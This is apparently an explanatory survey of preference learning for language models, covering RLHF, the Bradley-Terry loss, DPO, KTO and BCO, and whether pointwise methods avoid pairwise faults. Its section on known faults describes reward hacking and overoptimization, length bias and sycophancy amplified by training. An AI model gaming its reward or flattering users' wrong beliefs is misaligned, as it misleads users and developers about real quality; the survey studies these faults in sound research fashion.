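# Preference learning without pairwise score differences: methods that replace the standard reward model, and whether they avoid its faults

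## How pairwise reward modelling works and how it fails

Preference learning is the stage of language-model training in which developers use people's judgements of answers to change how a model responds. It comes after the model has learned to predict the next word across a vast body of text and, usually, to imitate a smaller collection of answers that people wrote. Neither step provides much information about which of two fluent answers a reader would prefer.

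Developers have mostly collected preferences by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking them to pick the better one. They fit a numerical score to thousands of these choices, then train the model to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score rests on a strong assumption that how often people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Newer methods drop one part or another of this approach to try to avoid its faults, but they remain a minority. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, the researcher Nathan Lambert observed that in practice almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings.

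### The standard pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the version that became standard. The team, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers to some 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the resulting model later served as the *reference model*. Further training starts from this model and should not move too far from it.

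The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from the imitation-trained model. Ranking was a quick way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The team then trained a *reward model* to predict which answer in each pair the contractors had ranked higher. This was a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

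The last step trains the *policy*, meaning the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (here PPO, proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become likelier. With nothing else in the objective, the policy would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model:

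$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and is zero when the two are the same. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

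The exact solution to this objective is a policy that gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an answer's odds relative to a rival answer by 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by about 22,000. When $\beta$ is small and the penalty is therefore light, small errors in the score can have very large effects on behaviour, which causes most of the problems described below.

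The method works. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss

To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Chess ratings rest on the same idea, on a different scale. The probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

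$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual justification for the formula. It assumes that each answer has a fixed worth, that a person perceives that worth plus some random noise, and that the person picks the answer with the larger total. If the noise is drawn independently for each answer from the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly.

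If two answers have scores 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the first answer 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores gives 12 and 11, which leaves the difference and the prediction unchanged. Doubling the original scores to 4 and 2 raises the difference to 2 and the prediction to 88%.

Training fits the scores by minimizing a loss, a number that is small when the predictions match the recorded choices. Write $y_w$ for the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost:

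$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, if the person chose the first answer, and about 1.31 if they chose the second. The quantity in brackets, the winner's score minus the loser's, is the *margin*, and a loss that depends only on the margin is a *pairwise loss*. Each training step pushes the winner's score up as hard as it pushes the loser's down.

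This loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, so Ouyang and colleagues had to shift every score to make the contractors' own example answers average zero. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally that adding to the scores any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. An answer that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another.

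### The same loss without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues used that freedom to remove the reward model altogether. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, starts from the exact solution above and runs it backwards. If the best policy follows from the score, then the score follows from the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

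The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant, a sum over every possible answer, which makes it impractical to compute. It is also the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears from their difference. What remains is the *implicit reward*: the log of how much likelier the policy makes an answer than the reference model does, times $\beta$. Write $\rho(y)$ for the policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's, so that the implicit reward is $\beta \log \rho(y)$. Putting implicit rewards where the scores stood gives the DPO loss:

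$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

Developers can minimize this loss directly on a fixed set of comparisons. The method is popular largely because it needs no second network and the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin rises to about 0.14 and the predicted preference to 53.5%. The margin and the loss are the same if the preferred answer instead falls to half its original probability and the rejected one falls to an eighth.

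### Six known faults

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving, or while harming, the quality it stands for. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* gives an early example from models trained to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 28-year-old asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. A policy that OpenAI had optimized too heavily against its reward model produced a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and became worse as it went on.

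Such cases follow a regular pattern called *overoptimization*, in which true quality rises, peaks and then falls while the measured reward keeps climbing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score during optimization.

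They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty). The best-of-$n$ curve is a simple hump. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance all the improvement has gone. The team chose this form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it at $n = 60{,}000$, a real prediction rather than a fit after the fact. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. More surprisingly, the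 KL penalty bought nothing that stopping early would not have bought, a result that Gao and colleagues warned might depend on their settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a policy could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow. If the law held exactly, squaring the size of the dataset would multiply the attainable gain by only 1.4. The exact form of the law is less certain than the slowness, because a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Both studies used a model in place of people, so the rise and fall in gold score is firmly established for proxies of a model's preferences, and extends to proxies of human preferences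 only by inference.

Quality still rises and then falls without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and its relatives, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, and found that it fit well. A quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well, so the evidence supports a rise and fall but not one particular equation.

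*Length bias* is a tendency to score longer answers higher than their content merits. OpenAI's summarizers came to write the longest summaries the rules allowed, because the labelers tended to prefer longer ones. People preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% once OpenAI controlled for length. Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found a much bigger effect in three other settings, where a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over models trained by imitation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds rank correlations of roughly 0.27 to 0.47 for length bias in recent reward models, including some trained to eliminate it. Some of that correlation may not be error, because people often want detail, which takes more words. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges this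 about its own attempt to drive the correlation to zero.

*Sycophancy* is agreement with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if labelers favor answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to favor them too, and optimization amplifies this bias. Suppose a model endorses a false belief in 30% of its answers and the reward model gives those answers one extra point. Under the exact solution with $\beta = 1$, the share rises to 54%. The paper also shows that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model almost always gives the same verdict whatever the user believes, because the reward then has little variation to act on.

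*Likelihood displacement* is a fall in the probability of preferred answers during preference training. The DPO loss allows it, as the arithmetic above showed. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that it happens in practice and that the lost probability can move to undesirable answers. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. In a more realistic test, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Likelihood displacement can be harmless when the probability moves to other wordings of the same answer. The risk is highest when the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers are similar.

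*Intransitive preferences* form a cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A. No set of scores can reproduce one, because the three differences around the loop must add up to zero. A cycle does not require anyone to be confused. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people, each perfectly consistent:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

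Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry fit to their pooled choices gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual split is always two to one.

The last fault is *disagreement averaged into one score*, and it can occur without any cycle. Even the screened contractors of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If 60% of people firmly prefer a blunt answer and 40% firmly prefer a gentle one, the fitted difference in score is 0.41. It would be the same if every person were nearly indifferent and chose the blunt answer six times in ten. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a result that pairwise choices alone cannot recover the hidden groups, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Optimization then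 amplifies the majority's preference. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy gives the blunt one 98% of the time.

### Three meanings of dropping the margin

Preference learning "without" pairwise comparison may mean any of three changes. A method can drop the *paired data*, so that nobody has to compare two answers. It can replace the *loss on the difference* between two scores with a *pointwise loss*, in which each answer contributes its own term regardless of how other answers scored. Or it can drop the *single score per answer*, and with it the assumption that an answer's quality is a number that stays the same from one comparison to the next. Methods often make only some of these changes.

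| Method | Human-labelled pairs | Loss on a score difference | One score per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, DPO | kept | kept | kept |
| SPIN | dropped | kept | kept |
| KTO | dropped | dropped | kept |
| Nash learning | kept | dropped | dropped |

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) needs only example answers. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, SPIN treats each human-written example as the winner and the model's own attempt as the loser, then applies a DPO-type loss. The loss therefore still uses a score difference, even though no one compared the answers. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) uses answers that people have marked good or bad one at a time, and Raheja and Pochhi write its loss as one term for the good answers plus another for the bad. Nash learning from human feedback keeps the comparisons but fits a model that takes two answers and outputs the chance that one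 beats the other. This model can represent cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The policy is then trained to win at least half the time against any other policy, rather than to reach a high score.

Many DPO variants belong in the top row of the table because they still depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared distance between that difference and a target margin. SimPO (simple preference optimization) drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length.

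The distinction matters because the six faults have different causes. Likelihood displacement comes from the loss on the score difference, at least in DPO, where the score is itself a probability ratio. Cycles are a problem for any method that gives each answer a single score, so a pointwise loss does not fix them. Disagreement is partly a problem of the single score and partly one of the data, since no loss can separate two camps if the labels do not record who gave them. Length bias and flattery can enter through the labels, because a person who likes long, agreeable answers will probably mark them "good" as readily as choose them from a pair. Overoptimization requires only an imperfect measure and enough optimization against it.

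## The case for comparing scores

There are two reasons to keep using the difference between two scores. First, people seem to judge more consistently when they compare two answers than when they grade one at a time, although the evidence for this is decent but uneven. Second, subtracting one score from the other removes influences that have nothing to do with either answer, but this requires conditions that preference data don't always meet.

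### Comparing and grading

An absolute scale has to be fine enough to register small improvements, and raters have to use it the same way for the first answer and the five-hundredth. Raters who compare two answers don't need a scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They found comparing easier than scoring "in some domains" and equally useful for learning what people wanted. Their contractors took three to five seconds per pair, but the clips lasted only a second or two, and comparing two long answers takes more work.

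Asking people to compare two items can give more accurate answers than asking them to score each one, even though two scores should contain everything a comparison does and more. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) randomly gave paid online workers either a scoring or a comparing version of seven tasks, then converted the scores into comparisons. Direct comparisons had lower error on all seven tasks and took less time, so people evidently don't compare two things by scoring each in their heads and subtracting. For distances between American cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted scores. For advertising taglines, probably the task closest to judging a chatbot's answers, the rates were 29% and 31%.

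A single comparison yields at most one bit of information, while a score can yield several. Shah and colleagues estimated the underlying quantities from five workers who made comparisons and from five who gave scores. Comparisons had half the squared error of scores for distances between cities, but did slightly worse for counts of spelling mistakes. Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial of both methods before choosing one.

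Later studies mostly favour comparing. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that eight annotators worked faster and agreed more when they compared instead of rating. For computer-generated gestures, *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) reported a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had the same experts judge the same Chinese paintings both ways. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the advantage remained when the team equalized the numbers. However, the comparisons did not set an overall level for the scores. Two methods of turning comparisons into scores diverged substantially until the team tied the scores to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed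 on.

The advantage is smaller in the studies that deal with text. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged translations in three ways. For English to German, agreement was 0.23 when they marked errors in one translation at a time, 0.36 when they marked errors in two side by side, and 0.24 when they only picked the better of two, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Seeing both translations helped a great deal when the translators also had to find the errors, but barely helped when they only made a choice, which is what most preference datasets record.

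In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings from 1 to 7 and direct choices for the same language-model answers. Human judges' ratings and choices disagreed on 58% of pairs. Near-ties explain part of this, because "equal" counted as a separate verdict and the disputed pairs were closer in quality. But people sometimes rated the denser answer higher and then preferred the more accurate one when comparing. The evaluation method also affected which system looked better. When people compared answers, a system that selected answers using comparison data improved on the base model's win rate by 11.2 points, against 5.3 for one that used ratings. When people rated answers, the gains were 4 points for the comparison system and 5 for the rating system. Ratings and comparisons seem to measure somewhat different things, so higher agreement on one doesn't make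 it the truer measure.

### What subtraction removes

Raters also use scales differently. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) describes a lenient reviewer who scores every paper between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who scores every paper between 0 and 0.4. If each reviews a different paper, the lenient reviewer's paper always gets the higher score. Leniency cannot affect which paper ranks higher when the same reviewer judges both.

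The same problem can mislead a reward model. Suppose a strict rater gives 1 to answers of 100 and 200 words on one prompt, and a lenient rater gives 5 to answers of 300 and 400 words on another. The best straight line through the four ratings is

$$\text{rating} = -1 + 1.6 \times \frac{\text{words}}{100}$$

A pointwise regression of rating on length therefore learns that every 100 words add 1.6 points, and a policy trained on it would learn to write needlessly long responses. A regression on differences within each prompt learns a slope of zero, because on each prompt 100 extra words went with no change in rating.

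Pairing isn't essential, because subtracting each prompt's average from its ratings and its word counts gives the same slope. Randomly assigning raters would also help, because their leniency would then be unrelated to length and, over thousands of prompts, would add noise but no bias. Prompt effects are harder to average out. If questions that call for long answers also tend to get high ratings, the false link between length and rating will remain however much data is collected.

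But if neither rater was strict or lenient, and the longer answers really were better, subtraction would discard the only evidence of that. It also doesn't remove a preference for length itself. If both raters had given the longer answer one extra point, the differences would show a gain of one point per 100 words, whether or not the extra words improved the answer.

Keeping only the order of the ratings also discards information. Wang and Shah proved this for the hardest case, in which two reviewers with unknown and arbitrary scales each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Always picking the paper with the higher score can do no better than a coin toss, but picking it with a probability that increases with the gap between the scores always beats chance. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, and the strict reviewer would give them 0.3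 and 0.2. The gap is 0.7 when the higher score is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, so a larger gap is stronger evidence that the higher score is right. With one of the formulas Wang and Shah suggest, the rule picks the better paper 52% of the time in this example. This refutes the common belief that uncalibrated scores contain no information beyond their order, but such a small improvement over chance is a weak basis for a reward model.

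### When differences beat ratings

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, worked out when subtraction helps a learner that already has numerical ratings. They assume that the true reward is the sum of an answer part and a prompt part:

$$r(x,y) = f(x,y) + b(x)$$

The learner can represent $f$, but $b$ may be anything, including something the learner has no way to represent. Only $f$ matters for choosing an answer, since $b$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. *Value regression* fits a function $g$ to the ratings. *Value difference regression* fits differences in $g$ to differences between the ratings of two answers, $y$ and $y'$, to the same prompt. Writing $s$ and $s'$ for the two ratings, they minimize the averages of

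$$\big(g(x,y) - s\big)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big([g(x,y) - g(x,y')] - [s - s']\big)^2$$

The simplest case is a learner that picks from a finite list of $K$ candidate functions. With $n$ prompts and $m$ rated answers to each, Lee and colleagues bound the squared error in the part of the reward that varies between answers. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are

$$\text{value regression:}\quad 2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2 + FR}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\right)\log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

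$$\text{value difference regression:}\quad \left(\frac{F^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2 + FR}{nm}\right)\log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

Here $F$ is the largest value any candidate takes, $R$ is the largest possible rating, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the ratings, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The important term is $\varepsilon$, the squared error of the candidate that best fits the whole reward, including the prompt part. It doesn't shrink with more data, but differencing eliminates it. Differencing also divides the $FR$ term by the total number of ratings instead of the number of prompts, which matters when prompt effects make $R$ much larger than $F$.

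These are upper bounds, and a worse upper bound doesn't prove worse performance. Lee and colleagues constructed a case in which value regression does fail. With scores put on a scale from 0 to 8, a good answer earns 7 and a bad one 6 on an easy prompt, while they earn 1 and 0 on a hard prompt. The good answer makes up a quarter of the sample on the easy prompt and three-quarters on the hard one. Good answers then average 2.5 and bad answers 4.5, although the good answer is better on both prompts, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A learner that can't represent the difference in difficulty will prefer the bad answer, and more data makes this mistake more certain. Value difference regression gets the order right as soon as one prompt's sample includes both answers.

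The failure in this example depends on the model's inability to learn which prompts get high ratings. A large reward model reads the prompt and can presumably learn much of this, so the danger is probably smaller in practice. But it cannot tell from the prompt how lenient an unnamed rater is.

For linear functions, which score an answer as a weighted sum of known features, neither value regression nor value difference regression is always better. Suppose there is one prompt, and the reward is proportional to a single feature that equals 1 for 99% of answers and 2 for the rest. Every rating helps value regression estimate the constant of proportionality. But only about 2% of pairs contain both kinds of answer, and the other 98% give value difference regression no information. Taking differences removes the bias caused by prompt effects, but it can make the estimate noisier when informative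 pairs are rare.

Lee and colleagues ran simulations with 200 prompts and eight sampled answers to each, varying the size of the prompt effect and how often the sample included the less common type of answer. They measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best answer. In this set-up, ignoring a prompt effect usually raised regret much more than differencing without need. With no prompt effect, value regression had lower regret than value difference regression whenever both types could occur, but by at most 0.004 on average. With the largest prompt effect and the rarer type at 2%, its regret was 0.25 higher. The exception was data with no informative pairs, where value difference regression had higher regret by as much as 0.84.

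A test on language-model answers gave a similar result when there were enough answers per prompt. The team took 1,000 answers from a small Llama model to each of 1,000 prompts, labelled them with existing reward models, and trained linear scorers on 800 of the prompts. With at least 64 labelled answers per prompt, value difference regression chose better answers on the other 200 prompts for all three reward models. With 512, it cut regret by 10% to 24%. The advantage was not consistent with fewer than 64, and few human datasets have close to that many rated answers per prompt.

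The theory also needs numerical ratings and at least two rated answers to each prompt, so that one rating can be subtracted from the other. Leniency cancels only if the same person rated both answers. Value difference regression uses the size of the gap between two ratings, but a person choosing between two answers reveals only which one they prefer. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry loss, and whether real rewards split neatly into an answer part and a prompt part. Earlier experiments comparing pairwise and pointwise losses had mixed results.

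### What a fitted score means

Most reward models learn from choices, and the Bradley-Terry formula may not describe those choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, asked what the fitted scores mean in that case. They first identified a situation in which the formula holds exactly. If the winning and losing answers to each prompt come independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$, the score is

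$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

An answer that makes up 6% of the winners and 2% of the losers scores $\log(6/2) = \log 3$, or about 1.1. This formula relies on the strong assumption that the winning and losing answers are independent. Some developers make the winning answer by editing the losing one, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the formula may not fit such data.

Even when the formula is wrong, training finds the scores whose predictions are closest, in KL divergence, to people's actual choices. This counts in the method's favour because the result still has a definite meaning. But the fit gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data, so the scores depend on which comparisons the developers collected.

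The three-person cycle from the previous section, where every majority was two to one, shows how much this can matter. The answers got equal scores there because the data covered all three pairs equally. If developers ask the same three people but never about A and C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly by scoring A above B and B above C by $\log 2$ each. It then predicts that people will choose A over C 80% of the time, though only a third would.

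More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on simulated choices that followed the formula and on others that didn't. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points where the formula held and 6.6 where it failed, even though the scores approached their best-fitting values in both cases.

Even when the formula holds, the choice of pairs affects how much a model can learn. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with *connectivity*. When connectivity is low, two scoring functions can agree on almost every training pair and still disagree about the answers they will later be used to score. The team trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the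 time. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity to the test, reached 78%, even though SHP had the smallest margins. Models trained on the two safety datasets, which had low connectivity, reached 74% and 75%. Connectivity did not fully predict accuracy, since the safety dataset with the lower connectivity produced the slightly better model of the two.

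## Training a model on answers marked good or bad

The opposite view is that one mark per answer, good or bad, is enough, so nobody needs to compare answers. The main argument is that marks are easier to collect than comparisons. A person using a chatbot normally sees one answer and may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Companies can collect many of these reactions cheaply, but they usually have to pay people to compare two answers to the same prompt.

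Marking answers can also take fewer judgements than comparing them. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* that comparing every pair among $K$ answers takes $K(K-1)/2$ judgements, while grading each answer once takes $K$. Ranking the answers, as OpenAI's contractors did, avoids much of the extra work.

Several methods train the policy on answers marked good or bad, without a separate reward model. The best known is Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*.

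### How KTO works

A KTO training example consists of a prompt, one answer and a mark of good or bad. The method first computes the answer's implicit reward, $r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y)$, as DPO does. The reward starts at zero and rises as the policy makes the answer more likely.

DPO would now subtract the implicit reward of the rejected answer. KTO has no rejected answer to the same prompt, so it subtracts a *reference point*, which is the average implicit reward of the answers the policy itself would write:

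$$z = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Measuring this properly would require the policy to write new answers at every training step, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the answers in the current batch, but matches each prompt with the next example's answer. With three examples, it scores the second answer as a reply to the first prompt, the third as a reply to the second, and the first as a reply to the third. For a batch of $m$ examples, the estimate is

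$$\hat z = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

where $y_{m+1}$ means $y_1$. KTO might therefore score a poem as a reply to a question about tax. This seems odd, but the correctly matched answers would be a worse yardstick, because people have often picked them out as especially good or bad and their scores are therefore extreme. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. They also found that developers can set it to zero if they have already trained the model to imitate the same good answers.

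The last step converts the distance from the reference point into a *value*:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(r(x,y) - z\big) & \text{if the answer is marked good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(z - r(x,y)\big) & \text{if it is marked bad} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") answers count. The loss for each example is its weight minus its value, so training raises the scores of good answers and lowers those of bad ones.

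Suppose $\beta$ and both weights are 1, and the policy has doubled the probability of a good answer. Its implicit reward is then $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the reference point is still zero, the value is 0.67 and the loss is 0.33, down from 0.5 at the start. But if the policy has also doubled the probability of the mismatched answers, the reference point rises to 0.69 and the loss returns to 0.5. The policy therefore cannot lower the loss just by making everything in the data more likely, and has to learn what makes this answer suit this prompt.

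The reference point $z$ uses the same divergence as the KL penalty in RLHF but plays a different role. Each training step treats $z$ as a fixed number, so it only affects how much each example changes the policy, and the loss never moves the policy towards the reference model to reduce $z$. KTO therefore counts as a pointwise method, even though other answers in the batch help to set $z$, because training does not raise one answer's score relative to that of a particular other answer.

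Both weights are 1 by default, but real data rarely has equal numbers of good and bad answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that the good answers together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, $\lambda_U$ would stay at 1 and $\lambda_D$ would be between 10 and 15. They suggest giving bad answers more total weight where avoiding harm matters most, such as in preventing toxic output.

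### What KTO borrows from prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain how people choose between gambles. In their account, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, grow less sensitive to further changes as gains or losses get larger, and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. With the median figures from their experiments, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula gives a gain of $g$ dollars a value of $g^{0.88}$ and a loss of $g$ dollars a value of $-2.25\,g^{0.88}$. Winning $100 is worth about 58 on this scale, and losing $100 about −129.

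KTO keeps the reference point and the declining sensitivity. It replaces the power function with the S-shaped $\sigma$, because the power function made training numerically unstable. Giving losses more weight is optional. The default weights are equal, and the recommended ones often favour good answers. Each answer's weight depends on whether it was marked good or bad, so a good answer keeps the weight $\lambda_D$ even when its score is below the reference point.

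The borrowing is therefore loose, and Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly don't judge text as they judge monetary gambles. When they replaced the S-shape with a straight line, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6% to 6.1%. But this doesn't show that KTO works because it imitates human psychology. Statisticians commonly use losses that flatten out for large errors because they limit the influence of outliers, a reason that doesn't depend on psychology. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) derives KTO's loss for a small classifier and describes it as a variant of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

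### The original claim

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or exceeded pairwise methods on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. They trained seven models from the Pythia and original Llama families and used GPT-4 to judge the results. Those models are now several generations old, so the finding explains why KTO attracted attention but may not hold for current models.

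The result also surprised the team, who had designed KTO on the assumption that a mark carries less information than a comparison, and that a larger supply of marks would make up for this. They had seen a hint in an earlier experiment that marks might be enough. A simple reinforcement learning method, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one, had matched DPO on every model except the largest.

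The team created the marks in these tests by splitting preference pairs and labelling each winner good and each loser bad. They called this assumption naive, since both answers in a pair may be good. To check that KTO wasn't benefiting from the pairing, they trained a model on only one answer per prompt, and in another test discarded up to 90% of the good answers. KTO still did at least as well as DPO.

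These checks show that KTO does not need both answers to a prompt, but they leave out a difficulty that users' marks create. Splitting a pair yields one good and one bad answer to the same question, so the good and bad answers cover the same topics. When users mark the answers, the topics may differ. If a chatbot writes good letters and bad code, most of the good marks will be on letters and most of the bad marks on code, and a model trained on them could learn to associate quality with the topic.

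### Binary Classifier Optimization

In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) addressed this difficulty and gave a simpler explanation of why training on marks works. Their method, BCO, trains the policy as a classifier that predicts whether an answer is good. The predicted probability is $\sigma(r)$, where $r$ is the implicit reward. The loss is *cross-entropy*, the standard loss for classifiers, which equals $-\log \sigma(r)$ for an answer marked good and $-\log \sigma(-r)$ for one marked bad.

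This loss has a direct connection to DPO's. Let $a$ be the implicit reward of a good answer and $b$ that of a bad answer to the same prompt. Multiplying out the two predicted probabilities gives

$$\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a} + e^{b} + e^{b-a}} \;<\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{b-a}} = \sigma(a-b)$$

because $e^{-a}$ and $e^{b}$ are both positive. Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

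$$-\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(-b) \;>\; -\log\sigma(a-b)$$

The right-hand side is the DPO loss. The two cross-entropy terms always add up to more than this loss, so a policy that makes them small also makes the DPO loss small. Each term involves only one answer, so the marks can come from different people at different times.

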